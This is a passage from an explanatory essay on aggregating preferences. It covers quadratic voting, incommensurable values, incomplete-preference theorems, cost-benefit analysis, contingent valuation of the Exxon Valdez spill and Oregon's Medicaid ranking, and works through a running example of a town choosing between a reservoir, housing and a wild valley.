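Under quadratic voting, the price is the square of the number of votes. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9, so the extra votes cost $1, $3, $5 and so on. The government then returns the money to all voters in equal shares. To see how many votes a person buys, let u be what winning is worth to her in dollars and p the amount by which each vote raises her chance of winning. If she buys v votes, her expected gain is puv and her cost is v². The gain from a little more voting is pu and its cost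 is 2v, so she does best where these are equal:

v = pu / 2

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with more at stake wins. Lalley and Weyl (2014) point out in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price works this way. If the price were the cube of the number of votes, someone who cared four times as much as her neighbour would buy only twice as many votes.

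Posner and Weyl give an example with thirty people. Ten would each gain $1,600 from a project, ten would each lose $800 and ten would each lose $400. With p at 0.01, they buy 8, 4 and 2 votes each, so the project wins by 80 to 60. It would have lost by 20 to 10 under majority rule.

In reality p is not quite the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl proved that when a population leans one way, a single person with extreme views on the losing side may buy enough votes to overturn the result. But in their model, as the group grows, the chance that such a person exists falls roughly in inverse proportion to its size, and the expected loss of welfare falls towards zero. Casella and Sanchez provide some evidence from voters' preferences in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2019). They ran an experiment on four California propositions and resampled the responses to simulate thousands of elections.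 Quadratic voting gave higher average welfare than majority voting. But compared with storable votes, a system in which people save up votes for the issues they care about, it more often let a minority win when the majority had more at stake.

### Wealth and collusion

Quadratic voting with money measures willingness to pay, and a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If a wealthy walker buys twice as many votes as a poor well-owner, she may care more about the valley or she may just have more money.

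Posner and Weyl reply that the rich could not use the system simply to take money from the poor. Imagine a plan to take $1 from each person in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to each person in the richest 1%. A rich person would spend at most $49, which buys seven votes. In a town of a hundred people, fifty poor residents could outvote her by spending 25 cents each on half a vote. This is a good answer about cash transfers, but it doesn't help much with the valley, because Posner and Weyl accept that the rich will pay more than the poor for any given benefit other than money. They also apply their method to California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, estimating the value of the right to marry partly from the cost of a wedding. They concede that gay and lesbian voters could have lost if they had been too few or too poor.

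One fix is to give everyone the same number of tokens, which they can spend only on votes. This removes the advantage of wealth, but a token then measures how much a person cares about one issue relative to the others on the ballot. A resident who would be devastated to lose the valley gets the same 100 tokens as one who is mildly interested in everything. Equal budgets therefore assume how strength of preference compares between people without measuring it, much as setting everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0 did.

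Collusion is a problem with either kind of payment, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls it the system's most concerning weakness. Ten votes cost one person 100 tokens, but two people who cast five each pay only 50 in total. People with different aims can also trade votes. Suppose two voters with 100 tokens each care about different projects. If each spends all her tokens on her favourite, each project gets 10 votes. If both split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets about 14. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain, a factor of √2, and warns of a simpler attack in online systems that don't verify identity. Someone who spreads 100 tokens over 100 fake accounts can cast 100 votes instead of 10.

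### The Colorado trial

In spring 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to help decide which bills to fund. According to The Colorado Sun, more than a hundred bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 different bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen, who led both efforts, called "this big blob" of bills with similar totals.

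This time each of the 41 Democrats got 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, as Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports. They voted anonymously. Nobody put all 100 tokens on a single bill, and many spread their votes widely. An equal pay bill came first with 60 votes, followed by "kind of a long tail", as Hansen put it in a *Wired* passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019). The winning bill averaged about one and a half votes per lawmaker, out of a possible ten each, so its support was broad but not necessarily passionate.

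Hansen was pleased with the clearer result, but it is hard to know how much quadratic voting changed. He thought many of the bills would have been funded under any method. Party leaders still had a large say and funded some low-ranked bills. The proposal to legalize sports betting got few votes, which Hansen thought was because lawmakers realized it would go ahead anyway. If so, the totals partly measured where lawmakers thought a vote would make a difference. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills that year instead, and their budget lead, Rachel Zenzinger, thought this was a simpler way to reach a similar outcome.

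Colorado legislators kept using the method. RadicalxChange, the foundation that helped to run the polls, lists further rounds in 2021, 2022 and 2023 in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. Hansen had said that anonymity let members vote for what they wanted without political pressure. In January 2024, however, the Denver District Court (2024) ruled in its *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* that the anonymous polls broke the state's open meetings law. The judge did not object to quadratic voting itself and called it a useful tool, but held that citizens were entitled to know how their representatives set priorities. By April, Democrats had brought in a replacement process, which Goodland reported on in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on*.

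### Adding or multiplying

Even if we could put everyone's utilities on a common scale, adding them up is only one way to combine them. Another is to multiply them, which favours options that leave nobody with very little. The result is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule better matches people's judgements. They asked American adults to imagine health policies affecting three equally large groups and to choose the "best compromise" from three proposals. In one scenario, the two serious contenders cut the cost of a medical visit as follows:

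| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times or years of life. When the two rules gave different answers and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Random guessing would have produced about 72 matches for each. With charts, between 145 and 165 responses matched the product, even when the chart displayed the sums as areas.

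The charts probably matter because the bare numbers were confusing. In scenarios where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses without charts picked it, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. Moore and colleagues also gave the problems to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. It too preferred the product when the rules disagreed. But in the simplest scenarios where the rules agreed, it picked the favoured proposal more often than chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product.

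People clearly disliked the lopsided proposals, but this isn't strong evidence that they reject adding utilities. The experiment treated dollars, days and years as if they were utilities. Someone who thinks the first $51 off a medical bill helps a patient more than the next $50 could choose the equal proposal because it has the larger sum of benefits. Multiplying the savings always ranks proposals the same way as adding their logarithms, which are often used to represent this kind of diminishing benefit. The word "compromise" may also have nudged participants towards equal shares.

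Moore and colleagues found that the sum and product rules disagreed in 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, but in under 1% of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

If the town multiplies utilities instead of adding them, the residents don't have to agree on a common scale, because doubling the walkers' utilities doubles the product for every option and can't change the winner. They do have to agree on a zero point, which in bargaining theory is what each side gets if the talks fail. If failure would be one unit worse for each group than its worst option, we add 1 to every number in the town's table, and housing wins with a product of 3.2, against 3.0 for the wild valley and 2.4 for the reservoir. But if the talks fail, the valley will presumably stay as it is. The walkers would then lose by agreeing to the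 reservoir or the housing, so no bargain can leave every group better off, and the valley stays wild.

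## Can preferences with no common scale be aggregated?

The town's sums and products required every resident to put a number on every option. Suppose the walkers can't. They care about two things in the valley, its solitude and its birds. The wild valley is much better for solitude than a reservoir, but the drought is driving the birds away, and the reservoir's open water would bring them back. Housing is the worst option for both, and the walkers can't decide which of the other two they prefer.

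People often compare things they can't measure on one scale, so the lack of a common unit for solitude and birds doesn't fully explain why they are hard to compare. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot imagines one society with basic liberties and enough wealth, and another that is richer but has no such liberties. Nobody can say how many dollars a liberty is worth, but anyone who thinks basic liberties matter more than extra wealth can rank the first society higher. In Boot's view, comparison fails only when neither value is definitely more important than the other and the options differ significantly in both.

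### The small improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known example in 1986. Someone could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form of the argument, which for the two careers runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
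3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good. If they were, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one.

The first and last steps together make the careers incommensurable. If they were tied, a small improvement to either one would settle the choice. Someone indifferent between two identical banknotes, for example, will take whichever comes with an extra penny. But the walkers would welcome a bird hide beside the reservoir and still be unable to choose between the reservoir and the wild valley.

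### Four explanations

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, which means no ranking of them is true. There are good reasons for each, and neither set defeats the other, so a person may choose either. If a council's options are incomparable, another study won't show which is better. The council may pick either one, but it can't honestly tell the losing side that the other option was better.

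Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, suggests that such options may instead be related in a fourth way, which she calls parity. Her main argument for it compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they work in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang thinks a small change in a single respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. Critics have questioned the assumption about small changes, which resembles the claim that removing one grain of sand can never stop a heap from being a heap.

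Parity matters to Chang because she thinks people can justify a choice between options on a par, but not between incomparable ones. They can also commit to one of the options on a par and so create a new reason for choosing it. If councils can do this too, the town could commit to never letting its wells fail again, which would give it a reason to stay with the reservoir.

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, explains the same cases without a fourth relation. Some shades of purple are definitely redder than a given orange, and some definitely are not. The shades in between have no definite answer because "redder" is vague. We could make the word precise in many ways, and a claim about redness is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Broome thinks "better" works the same way. It may then be indeterminate which career is better, so the argument's first premise is not definitely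 true.

Broome used to defend this view with the principle that if it is indeterminate whether X is better than Y, but Y is definitely not better than X, then X is definitely better. He changed his mind because of a counterexample in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, by his ally, the philosopher Luke Elson. Suppose a traveller wants to visit a large country and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case. Ireland is then definitely not better than France, so the principle makes France definitely better than Ireland. But France would be definitely better only if it were definitely large. Elson argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases without the principle.

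If Broome is right, a council facing a hard case can't say that either choice is definitely permissible. But it can change that by improving one option, since each improvement brings that option closer to being definitely better than the other.

Alternatively, one career may really be better and we don't know which. A council that believes this about its options should keep investigating as long as the likely benefit justifies the cost. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly thought that exact ties in hard court cases are very unlikely, so judges who think long enough should find that one side has a slightly better case.

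Boot's reply uses a simplified case in which there is nothing left to investigate. A hospital can afford to treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. It can treat the 500 sickest, who would each gain one year of healthy life, or the other 500, who would each gain two. Boot thinks neither policy is better. Even if the less sick patients would each gain four years, it is plausible that neither policy is better. If the two policies had been nearly tied, we would expect the extra two years per patient to make treating the less sick patients better.

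Boot also cites a study by Erik Nord, who asked people how much total health benefit they would give up to help the worst-off patients. The weights they gave these patients differed by a factor of 70. Boot takes this as evidence that no single weight is right. But the weights would also differ if each respondent had a definite view and they disagreed, so the study is weak evidence that any one person's preferences are incomplete.

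### Several utility functions for one person

The town can represent the walkers' preferences without deciding which explanation is correct. Danan and colleagues describe an incomplete preference by a set of utility functions. A person finds one option at least as good as another if every function in her set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree, the pair is unranked. For the walkers, the set contains these two functions:

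| What the function stresses | R | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitude | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Birds | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both functions rank R and W above H, but they order R and W differently. The set also contains every weighted average of the two. An equal mixture, for example, gives 0.6, 0 and 0.65. These averages don't change which pairs are ranked, because if both original functions score one option above another, so does any average of them.

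The set can describe walkers who are truly undecided, or walkers who have a complete ranking that the town has only partly discovered. In the second case, one function in the set is correct, and a better survey might find it. On Broome's account, each function is one way of making "better" precise.

Using this representation means taking a side in a dispute about risk. Andersson and Herlitz illustrate the dispute with fruit in *Value Incommensurability*. Suppose a woman can't rank an apple against a pear, even when ten cents is added to either one. One lottery gives her an apple on heads and a pear on tails. Another gives her a pear and ten cents on heads, and an apple and ten cents on tails. However the coin lands, she can't rank the two lotteries' prizes. But every utility function in her set gives the second lottery a higher expected value, so the representation implies that she prefers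 it. Some philosophers think that she could reasonably choose either lottery.

### A theorem for incomplete preferences

Harsanyi's theorem, which makes social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, assumes that everyone can rank everything. In 2015 Danan and colleagues dropped this assumption for both individuals and society, representing each preference by a set of utility functions. They assumed a version of the Pareto principle, that society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does. Under a technical condition, each of society's utility functions is then a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no negative weights. Society ranks one option above another only when all of its weighted sums agree.

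The proof is by contradiction. If some social function were not a sum of this kind, there would be two lotteries such that everyone finds the first at least as good as the second, but that function gives the second a higher value. Society would then fail to rank the first at least as high as the second, which violates the Pareto condition. The technical condition is that the collection of possible sums includes its own limits. It holds whenever each person's set consists of finitely many functions and their averages, as in the town.

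The Pareto condition has to cover more than unanimous indifference. If it required only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is, society could add one of a walker's utility functions and subtract another, so her own preferences would count partly against her.

In the town, the well-owners and parents keep their earlier utilities. With equal weights, the sums are:

| Walkers' function | R | H | W |
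|---|---|---|---|
| Solitude | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Birds | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Housing ranks above the wild valley in both rows. The reservoir ranks below both in the first row and above both in the second, so it is unranked against either. The town can rule out the wild valley, but it still has to choose between the reservoir and housing.

This is progress, but it depends heavily on the equal weights. If the walkers' weight rises from 1 to 1.2, the wild valley gets 1.7 in the first row and beats housing there. No pair is then ranked, so the town can't rule out any option. The Pareto principle alone wouldn't eliminate the wild valley, since the walkers prefer it to housing under both functions.

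The theorem also leaves society free to be more or less decisive than its members. The town could adopt the solitude function on the walkers' behalf and get a complete ranking of H, W, R. This would satisfy the Pareto condition but settle a question that the walkers could not. Alternatively, even if every resident had a complete ranking, the town could allow a range of weights, as Sen's partial comparability does, and leave some options unranked. It could also give the walkers a high weight when it uses one of their functions and a low weight when it uses the other. Danan and colleagues' conditions permit all of this, so the town needs further principles to decide how much of its members' indecision to keep.

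### Best and undominated options

A best option is at least as good as every alternative. The town has none, because neither the reservoir nor housing is at least as good as the other. Both are undominated, a weaker standard which requires only that no available alternative ranks above an option.

Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes maximizing, which means choosing an option that no other option is better than, from optimizing, which requires a best option. One reason he gives for studying the act of choice is that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey between two haystacks starves because it can't find a reason to prefer either. Neither haystack was best, but choosing either would have been maximizing, because starving was worse than both.

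The town could make a similar mistake. If the council waits until it can rank the reservoir against housing, the valley stays wild in the meantime, which is the only option the town has grounds to reject under equal weights.

Another rule is to choose an option that is best under at least one function in the set. Both rules allow the reservoir and housing, but they can disagree about compromises. Suppose an engineer proposes a smaller reservoir, with sums of 1.3 under the solitude function and 1.7 under the birds function. No other option beats it in both rows, so it is undominated. But it is never best, even under the averages of the two functions. A coin toss between the full reservoir and housing would do better in both rows, with expected sums of 1.4 and 1.8. A town willing to toss a coin therefore has no reason to build the smaller reservoir, but Sen's rule at least keeps that compromise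 available to a town that isn't.

### Can a series of permitted choices end badly?

Suppose the council compares the reservoir with housing, can't rank them, and picks the reservoir. A year later, before construction begins, someone proposes leaving the valley wild. The council can't rank this against the reservoir either, but accepts the proposal. The town now has the wild valley when it could have had housing, which scores higher under both functions. If the council then pays to revive the housing plan, it has also lost money.

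Broome thinks vagueness best explains what went wrong. The first decision was a mistake under the solitude function, which gave housing 1.6 and the reservoir 1.2. The second was a mistake under the birds function, which gave the reservoir 2.0 and the wild valley 0.8. Every average of the two functions also makes at least one decision a mistake. So the council definitely made a mistake, even though there may be no answer to the question of which decision was wrong.

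This explanation doesn't work if the options are truly incomparable, or on a par, because each decision was definitely permissible. Chang could say that the council should have committed itself to the reservoir and so given itself a reason to reject the wild valley. But she accepts that people sometimes drift into a choice without committing themselves, and councils presumably do too.

The council could also adopt a rule that it never moves to an option worse than one it has already turned down. This would have prevented the switch to the wild valley. But one of Broome's examples shows that the rule needs an exception. Suppose the council foolishly turns down a good housing plan in favour of a dam that may burst. Later, the only alternative to the dam is the same housing in uglier brick. The council should take it, because it is much better than the dam, even though it is worse than the plan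 the council rejected. The rule should therefore apply only when the new option is not clearly better than the current one.

With that exception, the rule answers most of the objection. But the council's permitted choices still depend on its past decisions, and a newly elected council may not feel bound by its predecessor's. Broome has argued that a person who openly repudiates an earlier choice isn't irrational, even if she ends up worse off than she might have been. A town can likewise change its mind without being irrational, but its residents still pay for the abandoned plans.

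### Is the final choice arbitrary?

Boot accepts that a council may choose an undominated option, but thinks this only partly justifies its decision, because the option it rejected was no worse than the one it chose. That doesn't matter when someone is choosing between two cheeses, but it does when a hospital has to tell 500 patients why it treated another 500 instead.

Andersson and Herlitz explain that adding a second criterion, such as cost, may not remove the arbitrariness. Suppose that leaving the valley wild is the cheapest option and housing is the most expensive. If the council compares the options in pairs, it chooses housing over the wild valley because housing ranks higher. The other two pairs are unranked, so the council picks the cheaper option in each, choosing the wild valley over the reservoir and the reservoir over housing. The result is another cycle.

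The council can avoid the cycle by considering all three options together. It first rules out the wild valley and then picks the reservoir, which is cheaper than housing. But if the housing plan had fallen through beforehand, the council would have picked the wild valley over the reservoir. An option the council rejects can therefore still change its decision, as the extra brick design did under Borda's rule.

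Andersson and Herlitz also describe a more attractive way to use the gap. Suppose one medical treatment would add more years to a patient's life and another would make those years healthier, and neither is better for her health overall. The patient can then choose for herself without conflicting with her doctor's duty to promote her health. Similarly, the town could hold a vote between the reservoir and housing. The well-owners would vote for the reservoir, and so would the walkers, since both of their functions rank it above housing. The reservoir would win by two groups to one.

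Boot rejects majority votes and coin tosses as ways to settle conflicting claims of justice. The parents have a legitimate claim to homes for their children, and losing a vote doesn't show that their claim was weaker. This is true, but if there is no reason why the reservoir is better than housing, no procedure could provide the one Boot asks for. A fair vote can still give the parents a reason to accept the decision as legitimate. That reason would be weaker if the same people lost every vote, or if the decision violated somebody's rights.

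### Goods that people value in different ways

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson would object to the calculation earlier, when the town asks how much the parents value the old churchyard. In her view, goods differ in how it makes sense to value them as well as in how much. For example, people love their friends and respect their dead, but they merely use a water pipe. On her account, being good is, roughly, being something it is rational to value, and a comparison of two goods' overall value is true or false only if making it has some practical point.

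Anderson gives three kinds of case in which comparing values may have no point. Ranking every work of art by its aesthetic value would be boring and foolish. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim instead of working out the best thing to do. And some goods play such different roles in our thinking that we can't sensibly weigh them against each other. If a woman could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she would ask what she owes her mother and her friend, not which of the two is worth more.

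Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare works of art, as when a museum can afford only one of two paintings, and that few decisions are like choosing how to spend a free Sunday. Chang also argues that two goods can be comparable even if they share no valuable property, so valuing them in different ways doesn't prove that we can't rank them.

Chang also doubts that refusing to trade two things means that they are incomparable. Raz had used the example of someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum of money to spend a month away from a spouse. Raz thought that treating companionship and money as incommensurable is part of having such a relationship. But if they were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, and people who turn down money for a friend usually think the friend matters more. Chang calls this emphatic comparability. It fits the indignation well,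 but less well with Raz's further claim that taking the money does not go against reason.

Even goods with a special status compete for time. Chang describes an emergency doctor who could work 20 hours a day but works 16, and spends some of the other four hours on good meals. She could have saved more lives, but few people would say she has misjudged the value of life. She still has to divide her day, just as a council with only one valley has to decide whether to flood the churchyard.

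The council therefore still has to choose despite Anderson's objection, but the objection suggests a better question to ask the parents. A survey of how much the churchyard is worth to them will produce a number for the table. But if the council asks what the town owes the families of people buried there, the parents may reply that they could accept a reservoir if the town moved the graves first, which wasn't one of the original options.

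## What happens when governments put prices or scores on qualitative values?

Governments often ask for the number anyway. A ministry deciding whether to flood the valley would probably carry out a cost-benefit analysis, which prices as many of each option's effects as possible and adds them up. The ministry would then either price the churchyard or describe it next to the total.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) sets out the British version. For the reservoir, the steps would go roughly like this:

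1. Officials say what the project is for and draw up a list of options, which must include carrying on as now.
2. They list each option's effects on everyone in the country over its whole life, which for infrastructure means 60 years.
3. They price the effects. Concrete has a market price. For effects that don't, officials look at what people do, such as how much more they pay for houses near green space or how far they travel to a free park. If there is no good evidence of that kind, officials can use surveys that ask people what they would pay.
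4. They shrink most future amounts by 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. A benefit of £1,000 in five years' time counts as £842 today.
5. They subtract the total costs from the total benefits.
6. They test how much the answer changes when they vary the uncertain assumptions.

Benefits are measured by how much people are willing to pay for them. If the total is positive, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. But nobody has to compensate the losers, so some people can end up much worse off even when the total is positive.

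### Whose pounds count for more?

Adding up willingness to pay favours the rich, as quadratic voting with money does. If a benefit raises a person's welfare by Δu, and an extra pound would raise it by λ, she would pay up to about Δu / λ pounds for the benefit. λ is smaller for a rich person, so she would pay more for the same gain in welfare.

The Treasury has a formula to correct for this:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

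A hypothetical town has two residents, in a country where the median income is £30,000. Ann would pay £900 to keep the valley wild, and Bob would pay £300 to have the housing.

| | Income | Would pay | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, for the wild valley | £60,000 | £900 | 0.406 | £366 |
| Bob, for the housing | £15,000 | £300 | 2.462 | £739 |

Applying the weights turns a £600 lead for the wild valley into a £373 lead for housing. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. If it were below about 0.79, the wild valley would still lead with the weights applied.

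An unweighted total still makes an interpersonal comparison, because it treats a pound as worth the same to Ann and Bob. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, nevertheless argues for basing the main estimates on ordinary market values, with effects on particular groups reported alongside, so that decision-makers can see efficiency and distribution separately. That is a good reason to show an unweighted total, but it doesn't justify leaving out the weighted one. The Treasury requires officials who use weights to present both.

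### The price of an oil spill

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Fishermen could calculate the value of their lost catch. But many Americans who would never visit Alaska also cared about the Sound, and economists call the value they placed on it passive use value. What people buy reveals little about this value, so economists usually have to ask about it. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a public good and ask people what they would pay for it.

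*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey of this kind that Alaska funded as it prepared to sue Exxon. Interviewers spoke to 1,043 people across the United States for about 40 minutes each. They spent almost half of that time explaining the damage and a plan to prevent another such spill, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound. Then they asked each person whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a certain amount in a one-off tax, and they varied the amount between people. At $10, 67% said yes, and at $120, 34% did.

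Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households and got $2.8 billion, which they considered a lower bound. The median is the most the plan could cost each household without losing a majority vote. Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's willingness to pay, so it requires the mean, which was higher because some people would pay a lot. The most conservative estimate of the mean was about $54, which brings the total to $4.9 billion. One of the models that gave higher estimates put the total at $7.2 billion.

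Exxon spent over $2 billion responding to the spill and settled for another $1 billion in damages. The Coast Guard later introduced a plan much like the one in the survey. When a tanker's steering failed after it left Valdez, its escort pushed it away when it was about 100 feet from the rocks.

The government also needed rules for future spills, so the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by Arrow and another economist, Robert Solow, whether it could trust such surveys. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that a good survey was reliable enough to be "the starting point" for a court assessing damages. Under their strict conditions, surveyors should preferably interview people in person, pose the question as a vote, and remind people of similar places that remain unharmed and of other things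 they could buy. When in doubt, they should choose the method that gives a lower figure.

The panel wanted low figures because it expected people to exaggerate. In one experiment, researchers asked people to donate to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers. More people agreed when the donation was hypothetical than when it was real, but those who gave real money gave about as much as the others had promised. A separate survey overestimated how many strawberries people would buy by as much as 50%.

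### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon commissioned its own research. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in Georgia. The questionnaires described migratory waterfowl dying in ponds of waste oil and asked how much each person's household would pay to cover the ponds with wire nets. The three versions of the questionnaire differed in how many birds the nets would save.

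| Birds saved | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Critics pointed out that the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so both may have sounded tiny. The answers also varied so much that the true mean for 200,000 birds could plausibly be about $37 higher than for 2,000. But even that would be less than 50% more money for a hundred times as many birds. Perhaps people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend much on the number of birds.

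Carson and colleagues reply that people in the Alaska survey did consider what their money would buy. Those who expected a second spill to do more damage than the first would pay more, and those who doubted that the escort ships would work would pay less. This is only modest evidence, because people who care more about the Sound may also expect worse damage. Varying the described damage at random would be a better test. A later survey on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico described a smaller set of injuries to some people and a larger set to others. People would pay more to prevent the larger set, but Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) describes the difference as not very large.

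### People who won't name a price, or name two

About 17% of people in the bird study didn't give a number. Another 8% answered zero and gave reasons that Desvousges and colleagues classed as protests, such as saying that the oil companies should pay for the nets. The researchers excluded both groups. In the Alaska survey, about 18% said without prompting that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. Carson and colleagues kept these people in, and estimated that without this objection the median would have been $37 instead of $30.

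Excluding the protesters makes sense if the aim is to measure how much people value birds, because a zero from someone who loves birds is misleading. But the protesters' answer was a judgement about who is responsible, much like that of the Lewiston parents who didn't want to live near radioactive waste, and no adjustment to the median can represent that judgement.

The surveys also asked what people would pay to prevent damage, although Exxon had already damaged something that arguably belonged to the public. The question that fits this situation is how much compensation people would accept. Arrow and colleagues agreed that this was the correct measure in theory, but recommended against using it because they expected unrealistically high answers.

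Even for ordinary goods, people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half the students in a class. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 to sell, while the typical buyer offered less than $3. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that selling prices were on average about seven times buying prices.

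The gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would accept to lose it is partly rational. A retired walker with £500 in savings can't offer more than that to save a valley, but she might refuse £50,000 in compensation for losing it. Before a ministry puts a price on her loss, it must decide whether she already has a right to the valley or has to pay to protect it, and her survey answers can't settle that.

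### Do people have a price before anyone asks?

Desvousges and colleagues note that contingent valuation assumes people have well-defined preferences that the survey itself doesn't affect. Psychologists have found good reasons to doubt this. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. One bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when naming a price. If so, which bet they seem to prefer depends partly on how they are asked.

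In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for each of several products, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one, so the digits affected their prices much more than their rankings.

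Something similar may have happened in the Alaska survey, which asked each person about a second amount after the first. Of the people who heard $60 first, about half said they would vote for the plan. Of those who heard $30 first, only 26% agreed to both $30 and then $60. Carson and colleagues suggest that some people took the higher figure as a sign that the government would waste the extra money. If so, their preferences may have been stable, and they were judging what they thought was a worse plan. Even so, asking about $30 first roughly halved the apparent support at $60.

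Arrow and colleagues noticed that market researchers are better at predicting which product people will prefer than at predicting how much they will pay. They suggested that the government agree on damages for a few reference spills, perhaps using a jury of experts. Later surveys could then ask whether a new spill was better or worse than those. This looks wise given the keyboard experiment, because it relies more on people's comparisons than on the prices they state, though the experts would still have to price the reference spills.

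### Is a bad number better than none?

In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), the economist Jerry Hausman, who had helped to analyse the strawberry data, argued that two decades of research had not solved the method's main problems. These were that people overstate what they would pay, ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and give answers that vary too little with the amount on offer. He thought that people often make up their answers on the spot. He concluded that having no number is better than using one from such a survey, and that governments should rely on expert opinion instead.

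Carson (2012) defended the method in the same journal issue as a practical alternative to leaving effects out of the analysis. When officials leave out an effect, it adds nothing to the total, as if nobody cared about it.

The disagreement depends partly on how officials treat a value that has no figure attached. Even a rough figure may improve the decision if they would otherwise count the value as zero, but a figure that could be several times too high or too low may do more harm than good if they would otherwise read a description and take it seriously. The evidence supports Hausman on the size of the amounts, but the surveys are still decent evidence that many people care about places they will never visit. A court awarding damages has to choose a sum of money, so a rough figure is more useful to it than to a council that only has to choose between a reservoir, housing and a wild valley.

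### Oregon's list

Around 1990 Oregon tried to score medical treatments. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer treatments. A state commission ranked over 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by a formula:

score = cost / (improvement in quality of life × years it lasts)

Quality-of-life ratings ranged from 0 for death to 1 for full health and came partly from a telephone survey of residents. A lower score meant a higher priority.

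The draft list of May 1990 ranked capping a tooth just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman if untreated. According to the physician David Hadorn, who analysed the list in 1991, a cap cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years, while the surgery cost about $4,015 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. Both therefore cost just under $120 per year of full health. The list also ranked splints for a painful jaw just above removing an inflamed appendix.

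The public objected, and the commission itself was unhappy with the results. Some of its data were poor, but better data would not have fixed the main problem, which was that the formula treated about a hundred capped teeth as worth as much as one operation that saves a woman's life. Hadorn argued that this conflicts with the "rule of rescue", people's sense that they must save an identifiable person from death if they can.

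The commission therefore stopped using the formula as its main guide. It sorted the treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by its own judgement, considering what residents had said at 47 community meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first. Within each category, it ranked treatments mostly by how much they helped, then moved some by hand when their positions looked wrong. The 1991 list had 709 items, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

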